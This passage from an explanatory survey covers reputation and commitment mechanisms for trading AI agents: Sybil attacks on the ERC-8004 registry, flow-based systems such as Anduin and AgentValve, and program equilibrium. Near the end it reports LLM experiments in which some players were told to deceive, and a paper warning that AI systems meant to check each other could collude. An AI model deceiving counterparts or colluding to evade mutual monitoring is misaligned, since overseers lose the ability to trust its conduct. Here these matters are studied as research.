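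A shared funder can also have an innocent explanation. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet, so the exchange becomes the first funder of thousands of unrelated wallets. Leaving out smart contracts does not solve this, because exchanges generally pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses, and anyone using the test would have to identify and remove those addresses. A platform that creates and funds wallets for its customers would cause the same problem, and so might a monitoring company that checks thousands of agents from several wallets of its own. Tags such as "contractrisk" and "trustscore", which are common on Base, suggest that some reviewers there are automated rating services of this kind.

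Exempting exchanges would help honest reviewers, but forgers could then easily avoid the test by funding each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. Nobody has a list of reviewers known to be genuine or fake to check the results against. The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent, some of whom may be honest.

Reviewers who are not independent are a serious problem for a client even if they are honest, because twenty wallets that belong to one rating company provide only one opinion. The scoring service Trust Agent therefore gives each group of reviewers with the same first funder one vote instead of discarding their feedback. Under that rule, the agents that lost all their feedback in the study would keep at least one vote, and a forger would need a separate source of money for every vote. Trust Agent acknowledges that the rule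 does not prove anyone's honesty.

### Who should do the filtering

The revision of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's standards site warns that summaries covering all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and its designers never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. They saw the registry's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and expected others to build systems that assess the reviewers and calculate scores. On this view, forged records are not a fault of the registry.

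Xiong and colleagues reply that the designers' intended defences do not yet work. Selecting reviewers requires knowing which ones to trust, and the reviewer reputation system that was supposed to provide this information does not exist. Selecting by tag fails because tags have no fixed scale. Outside scoring services can use better formulas, but they start from the same records, most of which have no verifiable transaction behind them.

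As the designers say, a careful reader can avoid the single-record attack. Quicknode ignores values outside the normal range, and a company that accepts feedback only from its own business partners is safe from false ratings sent from strangers' wallets. But the research agent needs the registry because it does not know the translation agent or any of its clients. To choose whose ratings to count, it would first have to decide whether to trust each reviewer, which is the same problem it has with the translation agent.

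### Proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction (whether a higher number is better), and that the contract enforce the range. They also recommend that one tag serve as the overall rating, and that the summary function use a median, or an average that leaves out the extremes, and limit how much any reviewer can contribute. That limit could also affect honest companies. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread explains that when a regulated custodian holds a company's keys, feedback appears under the custodian's key. If several companies used the same key, they would count as one reviewer.

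Another recommendation is that each feedback record refer to a transaction that the contract can verify. If that is impractical at first, the summary should at least report how many ratings refer to such a transaction. Requiring one would eliminate the cheapest forgeries, but an operator could still pay another agent it owns and lose only the fees.

The researchers therefore also want it to cost more to influence a score when the score protects more value. Reviewers could post a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating, or the registry could give more weight to ratings backed by larger payments. Deposits require someone to decide disputes, and weighting by payment brings the registry closer to computing reputation from the payments themselves. The standard should also include a default filter against Sybil attacks that limits the influence of wallets with the same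 funder, so that clients have some protection even if they never choose a filter.

For the Identity Registry, they propose a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide empty registrations. They would wait to combine scores across blockchains until each blockchain's own scores are reliable. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* already proposes combining them, which could let an operator forge a reputation on the cheapest blockchain and use it on the others.

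Developers had adopted parts of this by October 2026, but only in software built around the standard. QuantuLabs' software kit encodes revenue in a consistent format. Nuwa, which maintains a modified copy of the contracts, limits feedback to between 0 and 100. Helixa ignores the plain average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Each of these protects only the clients that use that product. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the ERC-8004 team and revised the study in response to its comments, but they still address their recommendations to a future version of the standard.

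## Reputation that false identities cannot inflate

Medians and limits on extreme values would make ERC-8004's scores harder to forge, but an operator with enough wallets could still outvote honest reviewers. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, identified why a cleverer formula would not remove the problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises their result: no symmetric reputation function is proof against Sybil attacks, but some asymmetric ones are. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the identities leaves the scores unchanged.

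### Copying the whole market

Symmetric scores are vulnerable to a copying attack. Suppose clients A and B have praised an honest translation agent, T, and nobody has praised a cheat, C. C's operator creates four new identities, A′, B′, T′ and C′, and has A′ and B′ praise T′. The record now has two identical halves. A symmetric score can depend on who rated or paid whom, and how much, but not on names, so it must give T′ the same score as T. The operator, whose only identity used to rank below T, now has one that ties with it. Any filter that rejected the false half would reject the honest half too. The attack fails only against symmetric scores that never rank one agent above another, which are useless to clients.

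The attack fails if client A calculates the scores itself, starting from its own purchases. A has bought from T and never from T′. The false client A′ has fake purchases from T′, but A has no reason to rely on A′. The two halves are no longer interchangeable, because only one contains the starting point. However, T no longer has a single public reputation, since it may have a good score with A and no score with a client that has no connection to T.

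Calculating reputation from the client's own position in the network does not by itself stop false identities from inflating it. One well-known method takes a random walk along links from the client, returns to the client every so often, and scores agents by how often it visits them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple attack on this method. The attacker creates one false identity and links it to their own identity with very heavy links in both directions, so a walk that reaches the pair tends to stay there.

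### Maximum flow and cuts

Maximum flow is another way to calculate a personal score. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft internet specification, offers it as an alternative to the random walks in *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022). Each link between two agents has a capacity, which is the amount of trust, in dollars, that one places in the other. The maximum flow is the most trust that can pass from the client to a provider along all paths together without exceeding the capacity of any link.

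Suppose the research agent has a link of capacity 15 to a search service it often uses. An attacker has done honest business with both, so the research agent has a link of 10 to one of the attacker's identities and the search service has a link of 10 to another. The attacker has also created links of 1,000 among its own identities. The research agent can send the attacker 10 directly and 10 through the search service, for a total of 20.

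All trust that reaches the attacker must cross one of those two links, each with a capacity of 10. They form a cut, a set of links whose removal would leave no path from the client to the attacker. No flow can exceed the total capacity of a cut, so the attacker's score cannot exceed 20 whether it has five identities or 10,000. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar example. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. If the research agent's link to the search service had a capacity of 4, the smallest cut would be the research agent's own two links and the score would be 14.

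A method is value-sybilproof if an attacker cannot raise its own score by creating false identities. It is rank-sybilproof if false identities cannot lift the attacker past an agent that used to score higher. Stannat and colleagues write that maximum flow has both properties, but that it is no longer rank-sybilproof if the attacker can also withdraw its own links. Suppose a client trusts agent M for 6 dollars and agent N for 4, and M trusts N for 4. M scores 6, and N scores 8 because it receives 4 directly from the client and 4 through M. If M withdraws its link to N, N's score drops to 4 and M ranks first with its own score unchanged.

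The protection of scores applies to each identity separately, so an attacker with 10,000 identities can have a score of 20 on each. If clients pay each identity as many dollars as its score, they can lose 200,000 dollars even though the cut is only 20. To prevent this, each payment has to use up the trust it relies on.

### Bazaar

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) proposes a system of this kind for sites such as eBay, where one user had created 260 accounts, fabricated feedback and stolen over $717,000. The link between two identities has a capacity equal to the total value of their successful deals. Before a purchase, the marketplace checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller covers the price. If it doesn't, the marketplace can block the purchase or require escrow.

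If the purchase goes ahead, Bazaar lowers the capacity along the chosen paths by the price until the buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback restores the capacity and adds a direct link worth the price. Neutral feedback, or no feedback by the deadline, only restores the capacity. Negative feedback makes the reduction permanent. If victims report every fraud in time, a group of dishonest identities can steal no more from honest users than the value of the successful deals it has had with them.

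Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of British eBay data, covering about £125 million in purchases. Bazaar would have flagged over £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback, and it rarely obstructed honest users. But it needs a marketplace operator that sees every deal and can intervene. An open market for agents has no such operator, although its payments are public.

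### Anduin: ranking providers by payments

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the company behind USDC, used those public payments to rank providers a buyer has not tried. Their system, Anduin, requires no reviews, deposits or changes to x402. They tested it on 66 million x402 payments they had collected, worth 6.1 million dollars in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains.

Anduin looks for three-step routes from a buyer to a new provider. The first step goes from the buyer to a provider it has already paid, the second to another customer of that provider, and the third to a new provider that this customer has paid. For example, if the research agent and a library's agent have both paid a search service, and the library's agent has also paid the translation agent, there is a route from the research agent to the translation agent. The weight of each step is usually the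 number of dollars paid in the last 90 days.

Simpler rules fail because an attacker can pay itself. If a ranking counts a provider's customers, the attacker can use other wallets to buy from itself, at an average fee of 1.7 cents per payment. Counting only customers who have also paid the search service adds little protection, because a false customer qualifies with one tiny payment. Adding up what those customers have spent is even worse, because a single false customer can qualify and then send any sum to another of the attacker's wallets.

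The flow-based rules give a false customer no more weight than the amount it has paid to providers the buyer already knows, and the attacker does not get that money back. Suppose the research agent has paid the search service 4 dollars. One fellow customer has paid 8 dollars each to the search service and the translation agent, and a second has paid 1 dollar to each. Under the maximum-flow rule, the translation agent scores 4, because all the trust has to pass through the research agent's 4-dollar link to the search service. The summation rule gives each fellow customer a separate copy of that link, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified rule pools the two copies into a capacity of 8, so the first customer can use more than 4 and the score is 8.

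Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker can create any number of identities and move money among them by paying only the fees, and that it controls none of the providers the buyer has already paid. They prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars at those providers cannot score more than *m* under any of the three rules. The payments from its false customers to those providers form a cut of capacity *m*, and every route to the attacker crosses that cut. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker.

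To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June 2026 and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in those 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider that was new to them. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidates to choose from. Ramji and colleagues also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given place on all 813 buyers' lists.

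| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage** | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| **Spending by fellow customers** | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| **Number of fellow customers** | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| **Maximum flow** | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| **Summation** | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| **Amplified** | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rule did slightly better, at 23.6%, when it used the logarithm of the dollars paid, but the attack costs apply to the version in the table, which adds fees to the dollars. Counting fellow customers predicts purchases about as well as the amplified rule, but first place costs 23 times as much to buy under the amplified rule. The maximum-flow rule is inaccurate mainly because several candidates often reach the same ceiling, and 78% of buyers had ties.

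Ramji and colleagues define usage ranking by the number of distinct buyers, and under that definition an attacker could outrank any provider for about 2,300 dollars. The figure of 217,539 dollars for first place must instead be the price of matching the leader's payments, because it represents 12.8 million fees, far more than the number of buyers.

The 8,259 dollars is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. An attacker can do much better by choosing its targets. The largest buyer had spent 12,612 dollars, and reaching first place on its list cost only 291 dollars. If that buyer spent the same amount again, an attacker that captured more than 2.3% of it would recover the outlay, even without counting the value of the services it bought from honest providers.

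### AgentValve: limiting what clients can lose

Anduin protects a ranking, but a client that pays a highly ranked cheat still loses the whole payment. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, limits that loss instead of ranking providers. It does this by adapting Bazaar to a blockchain.

A client first asks a pathfinder, a program that searches the public network of links, for a route with enough free capacity to the provider. Anyone can run a pathfinder, and nobody has to trust it, because a smart contract checks the route. The contract then pays the provider and reserves the payment amount on the route's links in a single step, so two payments cannot rely on the same capacity. The client's feedback has the same effects as in Bazaar, except that positive feedback creates a link only from client to provider. AgentValve never refunds a cheated client.

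Suppose three clients each try to buy a 10-dollar translation from a different identity of the same attacker behind two links of 10. The first two payments reserve the full capacity of 20, so the contract refuses the third. If the attacker cheats the first two clients and both complain, that capacity disappears permanently. At any moment, honest agents stand to lose no more than the total capacity of their links to dishonest ones. In simulations with 10,000 false identities, AgentValve kept to this limit, while rules based on total positive feedback authorised 10,000 times as much.

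The limit does not apply to cumulative losses, because honest sales create new capacity, and so do the fees new providers can pay to enter. A missed deadline can be more damaging. If the research group discovers only after the deadline that its translation is full of errors, the contract has already released the reserved capacity, and the provider can use it to cheat the next client.

Clients can also be malicious. Post and colleagues argued that buyers have no reason to complain falsely, since a false complaint destroys capacity on their own links. But an attacker who wants to disrupt the market may accept that loss. The attacker could route a payment through honest agents and then complain, which would destroy the capacity on every link along the way.

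AgentValve limits the damage by requiring an attacker to pay honest providers and rate them positively to get links into the honest part of the network, and by capping every path at *H* links. For each dollar it has paid to honest agents, an attacker can therefore destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. With paths of up to six links, an attacker that has paid 100 dollars can destroy at most 500, and a tighter calculation by Zhang and colleagues reduces this to 400. But these limits are based on gross payments. If a provider refunds the attacker, the capacity remains, so the attack may cost much less than the payments suggest. An attacker can also keep honest clients out without destroying any capacity, by reserving a route, staying silent until the deadline and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

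Admitting a payment over a single direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, and the client's feedback adds roughly 1 to 7 cents. These fees are affordable for a 10-dollar translation, but admission alone costs at least four times the price of a one-cent query. Anduin, by contrast, adds no transaction to the payment.

Coverage is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues built a test network from transfers between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum, treating each transfer as a satisfactory purchase. The network had 1,055 owners, and a path connected only 1.8% of possible payer-recipient pairs. Even when they sampled only connected pairs, half of the payments failed under the most permissive limits they tested. Almost all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks, but until a market is that dense, AgentValve would block most deals between strangers.

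### Newcomers, patient cheats and compromised providers

Anduin gives no ratings to a buyer with no payment history, but one payment to a known provider is enough to start getting them. A new provider has no rating until it is paid by a customer who has also bought from another buyer's provider. An honest newcomer might therefore use the attacker's method, buying from a popular provider through a second wallet and then paying itself from that wallet.

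AgentValve lets newcomers in through TrustRoots, which are agents it assumes to be honest. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link of the same value from a TrustRoot, as long as the TrustRoot's budget lasts. New clients can make their first payments through these links. A cheat that pays 10 dollars to join and then steals 10 gains nothing, provided its victim complains in time, while an honest provider can reuse the link's capacity for many sales. Honest providers still have to pay the fee, just as honest newcomers bear the dues that arise when names are easy to replace. Somebody also has to choose the TrustRoots, which brings back a small central authority. Instead of a non-refundable fee, Bazaar accepts a refundable deposit or a link from a friend, who stands to lose capacity if the newcomer cheats.

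The limit still holds for an attacker that starts out honest, but each honest sale raises it, so the attacker can do more harm. If the translation agent completes twenty 10-dollar orders and every client is satisfied, it gains 200 dollars of capacity in AgentValve. It can then take another 200 dollars from new clients and deliver nothing.

Anduin offers less protection here because it has no way to record a complaint. Under x402 the client pays first, so a payment from a cheated client looks the same as one from a satisfied client. That payment can also open a new route to the cheat. The proof that an attacker's score is limited does not cover routes through real customers, and the cheat's rating falls only as old payments drop out of the 90-day window.

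If an attacker takes over a provider that the buyer already pays, Anduin's second assumption fails. False customers can then pay that provider, and the attacker gets the money back. If the research agent has spent 4 dollars at the search service, each false customer can add up to 4 dollars to the attacker's score under the summation rule, for two fees of 1.7 cents. The amplified rule has the same weakness. The maximum-flow rule is less accurate but limits the damage, because the score gained through the search service cannot exceed the 4 dollars that the research agent paid.

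AgentValve's limit still holds after such a takeover, because the compromised provider counts as dishonest. The attacker can take up to the capacity that honest agents have extended to that provider, which might be large for a popular search service. The limit depends on the TrustRoots staying honest.

Payments are also a weak sign of quality. Ramji and colleagues tested whether Anduin could predict which provider a buyer would pay next, not the quality of the work. In their data, 51.1% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment, and the records do not show whether the buyer was disappointed or needed the service only once. Repeat business is more informative. When the researchers weighted links by the number of different days on which a buyer paid, the amplified rule ranked the next provider first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. A forger would have to pay a fee and wait a day for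 each unit of that weight.

AgentValve asks clients to judge the work, but many cannot do so reliably. A research group that cannot read Japanese may be pleased with a fluent translation that gets the findings wrong. The group's positive feedback then adds 10 dollars to what the provider can take from later clients.

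## Commitments that depend on what the other agent has committed to

Every reputation system depends on past dealings. Two agents that have none can still cooperate if each can bind itself in a way the other can check before acting.

### What counts as a commitment

According to *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a player can do better in a game by binding itself in advance. The player might hand the decision to a representative with instructions that nobody can revoke. The commitment must be binding, and the other side must know about it before acting. Otherwise, the other side has no reason to act differently.

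A promise is weaker, because it does not change what either side gains by cheating. A threat that a party cannot carry out is no better. For example, the research agent could threaten to have the provider's servers seized, but the provider can ignore the threat if it knows the agent cannot do this.

In cryptography, a "commitment" binds a party to a value but not to an action. The party chooses a value, adds a random number and publishes a hash of the two. Nobody can work out the value from the hash, and the party cannot later reveal a different value that matches it. The translation agent could publish such a hash of its finished translation before the client pays. The hash would later prove that the agent had not altered the text, but it would not oblige the agent to hand the text over.

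### Conditions on both sides

A client can resolve the prisoner's dilemma by committing to pay if and only if the provider translates, but not by committing to pay unconditionally. The conditional commitment works when one side commits and the other responds. When both commit at the same time, their conditions can become circular.

Kalai and colleagues give several examples of conditional commitments that fail to determine a single outcome. If each player commits to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. Two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars cannot both keep their promises.

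Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on the resulting action. Suppose two people are divorcing, and each can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards tough ones. The lawyers know each other's type, so every pair of choices leads to exactly one outcome. Neither spouse can do better than hiring a flexible lawyer, because hiring a tough one would make a flexible lawyer on the other side aggressive too.

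Some American states have made such a commitment by joining the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which Dafoe and colleagues cite. Each state commits to giving all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same. Each binds only itself, but together their commitments are equivalent to a joint agreement.

### Programs that read each other

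A program can make its commitment depend on another program's by reading that program's code. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that such games could model smart contracts and AI agents whose code others can inspect.

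The simplest cooperative program follows the rule "if the other program's code equals mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If the research agent and the translation agent both submit it, each program finds that the two texts are equal and cooperates, so each agent gets 2. If the translation company submits anything else, the comparison fails and the research agent's program does not pay, so the company can get at most 1. The same is true for the research agent, so neither gains by switching, and the two cooperate in a game they play only once.

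But the programs have to match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an added comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would lead the other program to defect. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the further examples of an extra space and of the same rule written in a different order ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate").

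Two companies that both want to cooperate but write their programs separately will therefore almost certainly defect against each other. They could agree on a text beforehand, or a standards body could publish one for everyone, but each revision would split the market into agents that had updated and agents that had not. A program could also carry a list of other programs to accept, but its author would have to know them all in advance.

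### Cooperating when there is a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of program texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

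The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots face each other. The client's program pays only if it can prove that the provider's program will translate, and the provider's program translates only if it can prove that the client's will pay. This looks like an endless regress, and mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the question. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

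Let P be the statement "the client's program pays and the provider's program translates". If a proof of P exists, it also proves that the provider's program translates. The client's program is searching for a proof of this, so it pays. By the same reasoning, the provider's program translates. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

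The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. Oesterheld notes in the interview that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in this argument. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise, would both defect.

Because the proof concerns what a program does, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself that contain extra comments or use another programming language. A real program cannot search for ever, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that Andrew Critch proved a version of the result for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later proposed a program that looks for an easier proof, that if it cooperates, the other program will too. When such a program meets a copy of itself,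 the two halves of that statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

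### Cooperating by simulation

Proofs are hard to find for complicated programs, and Cooper and colleagues warn that they may be impossible for a large neural network. It is easier to run the other program and see what it does. But if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses randomness to avoid the endless loop. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. Suppose both agents use this program with *e* = 0.05. The client's program usually simulates the provider's, which usually simulates the client's, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates immediately, which ends the chain. Every program above that level copies this action, so both agents always cooperate.

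The chain contains (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations on average, which is 19 in this case and 99 if *e* is 0.01. Oesterheld agrees in the interview that this is wasteful and suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

A provider that always sends nothing gets 3 points when the client's program pays outright and 1 point otherwise, so on average it gets

3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

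An honest provider earns 2, so constant defection earns less whenever *e* is below one half. With *e* = 0.05, it earns 1.1.

Cheating some of the time is no better. If the provider translates with probability *p*, the client pays with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. In the payoff table, being paid adds 2 points to the provider's result and skipping the work adds 1, so the provider can expect

2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

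If *e* is below one half, this rises with *p*, so the provider does best by always translating. The limit on *e* depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds for the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

The calculation assumes that the provider's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real transaction. If it could, it would translate in the simulation and send nothing in the real transaction. The assumption holds for a program whose only input is the other program's code, but not for a deployed agent that can check whether money has arrived in its wallet.

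The table shows the points that each program gets against four opponents, with *e* = 0.05 for Oesterheld's program.

| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code equals mine** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

Companies do not all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that four programs all cooperate with one another: his own, FairBot, a slightly relaxed PrudentBot, and the program by Critch, Dennis and Russell. PrudentBot has to be relaxed because Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates even with a program that always defects. Only the program that compares texts cooperates with none of the others.

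Simulation is harder with three or more parties. A program that simulates two others sets off an average of 2 − 2*e* further simulations at every step, or 1.9 with *e* = 0.05, so the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting the programs read from a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines when they all stop. Without shared randomness, two programs that simulate the same third party may get different results. One may then punish it while the other keeps cooperating, which won't deter cheating if deterrence requires both to punish.

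### Too many equilibria

In their commitment folk theorem, Kalai and colleagues showed that every two-player game with a finite number of actions has a set of conditional commitment devices whose equilibria produce every pair of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if the players could get it on average from some mixture of the game's outcomes. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure even when the other tried to minimize its payoff. The devices are voluntary, so either player can still play without committing.

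Some mixtures require the players to randomise jointly. Each player chooses its device at random, though the devices themselves do not randomise. The two choices together determine the outcome, so neither player can fix it alone. If two agents could not choose simultaneously, they could use cryptographic commitments to seal both choices before revealing either.

In the translation deal, each agent can secure 1 point by defecting. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both cooperate and get 2 points each, but also one in which the client always pays and the provider translates only 60% of the time. The client then averages 1.2 points and the provider 2.4. In money, the client gains 2 dollars per deal instead of the 10 it would gain in an honest exchange, and the provider gains 7 instead of 5. The client accepts these terms because the provider's device never translates for a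 client that refuses them. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since each side can submit a program that defects whatever the other does.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the agents will reach. If the provider's program accepts only the 60% terms and the client's accepts only an honest exchange, each punishes the other and both agents get 1. Oesterheld says in the interview that he has mixed feelings about such results because they allow so many bad outcomes. Two agents are also less likely to settle on the same equilibrium when there are so many.

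In *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, Xiong (2018) asks where commitment devices come from and proposes to design them. He proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off. That rules out mutual defection, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the gains. The 60% terms, for example, are also efficient, because any improvement for the client would make the provider worse off.

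Kalai and colleagues also assume that both players know all the payoffs. The translation agent knows its own computing costs, but the research agent probably does not know them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to such cases with devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. It gives examples where these devices lead to efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure could not achieve. The cost of running the programs also matters if a deal is worth only a cent. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reduces each player's payoff according to how long its program runs, and still obtains a folk theorem.

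### Language models as authors and readers of programs

People had to write the programs in this theory until language models could write code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether the models could read such programs and write their own.

Their reading test, SPARC, uses the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models must predict whether a strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the strategies. It did as well when the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names (88.0%), and only slightly worse when they scrambled every name in the code (84.2%). Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference, raising the small model Mistral Small from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. These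 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

The test covers only part of what a cautious client would need to know. A strategy that always cooperates and one that retaliates against defectors both pass, although they would respond very differently to a client that cheats. The test also included no strategies written to mislead a reader. The models made more mistakes with programs that act partly at random, as Oesterheld's does.

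Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players, in ten runs of ten stages each. At each stage, the two programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players gain one point for each coin of their own colour they collect and lose two points for each one their opponent takes. Before writing its next program, each player could read the one its opponent had just used. Some players were told only to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

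All three types scored best against the cooperative players. The other two types moderately exploited the cooperative players, but the deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers also modelled a population in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative players was stable, but so was one of only deceptive players. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

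These results are only weak evidence that agents can reach a program equilibrium. Each program played ten rounds, so it could cooperate by copying the opponent's previous move without reading any code. Programs in the prisoner's dilemma largely did this, becoming simpler and basing their choices on past moves. In both games, the programs made most use of the opponent's code at the first stage and much less afterwards. The model did respond to the opponent's code when it rewrote its own program, and only 9.9% of later programs showed no such response. But this makes the model's next revision depend on the opponent's code, and does not bind the current program. A one-round game would be a better test, because only reading the code could support cooperation.

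In practice, agents will often have only partial knowledge of each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the code itself. If the probabilities single out one program, the game is Tennenholtz's, and if they reveal nothing, it is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In experiments between these extremes, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in an evolving population. The paper presents this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use the same information to collude.

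### Proving which program an agent runs

A program equilibrium holds only if each party runs the code it publishes. Otherwise, the translation company could publish FairBot but run a program that never delivers.

Hardware attestation is one way to prove which program is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor. The processor loads the program into a protected area of memory, hashes the program and signs the hash. The research agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the published program. This usually adds little to the cost of running the program, but the operator needs a suitable processor, and the client has to trust the manufacturer.

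The main weakness of attestation is that an operator who extracts the key can sign a hash for any program. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors, and an operator has better access to its own machine than any outside attacker. The hash also identifies the program's text rather than its behaviour, so a harmless update changes it, just as an extra space defeats the program that compares code. Attestation covers only what runs in the protected area. If the company keeps a second copy of the wallet's key elsewhere, it can move the money without the attested program.

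A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need to trust a manufacturer. The provider runs a program and produces a short proof that this program, on this input, gave this output. Anyone can check the proof quickly. The provider doesn't have to reveal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can publish a hash of them once and then prove that each output came from weights that match the hash.

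For a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. The translation agent spends 5 dollars on computing and earns a profit of 5 dollars, so it would lose money if the proof cost more than the translation. Such proofs are therefore better suited to a small program that decides whether to pay than to the model that translates. They also show only which model produced the translation, not whether it is accurate.

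Smart contracts make it much easier to verify which program is running. Their code is public, and the computers that maintain the blockchain all execute it and agree on the result. A contract can check another contract's code against a known hash before interacting with it. Requiring an exact match is less limiting here because developers can deploy identical copies of a published contract.

Every action on the blockchain costs a transaction fee, which can exceed the value of a very small deal. Some smart contracts let their owner replace the code later, so a client has to check for this. Without that ability, however, the owner cannot fix mistakes in the code. A contract is also far too limited to run a language model, and it has no access to information from outside the blockchain unless somebody submits it.

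### Whether a model's weights can serve as code

Anyone who has a language model's weights can run them as a program, but the weights are not readable in the way that FairBot's code is. A client could still use Oesterheld's method, because simulating the model does not require understanding its weights, but the client is unlikely to be able to prove anything about what the model will do.

Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the prompt as the program and the model as its interpreter. Oesterheld calls this partial transparency in the interview, because the other side can read the prompt but learns little from the weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters that read the other side's program and respond to it, so the result is a prediction rather than a proof.

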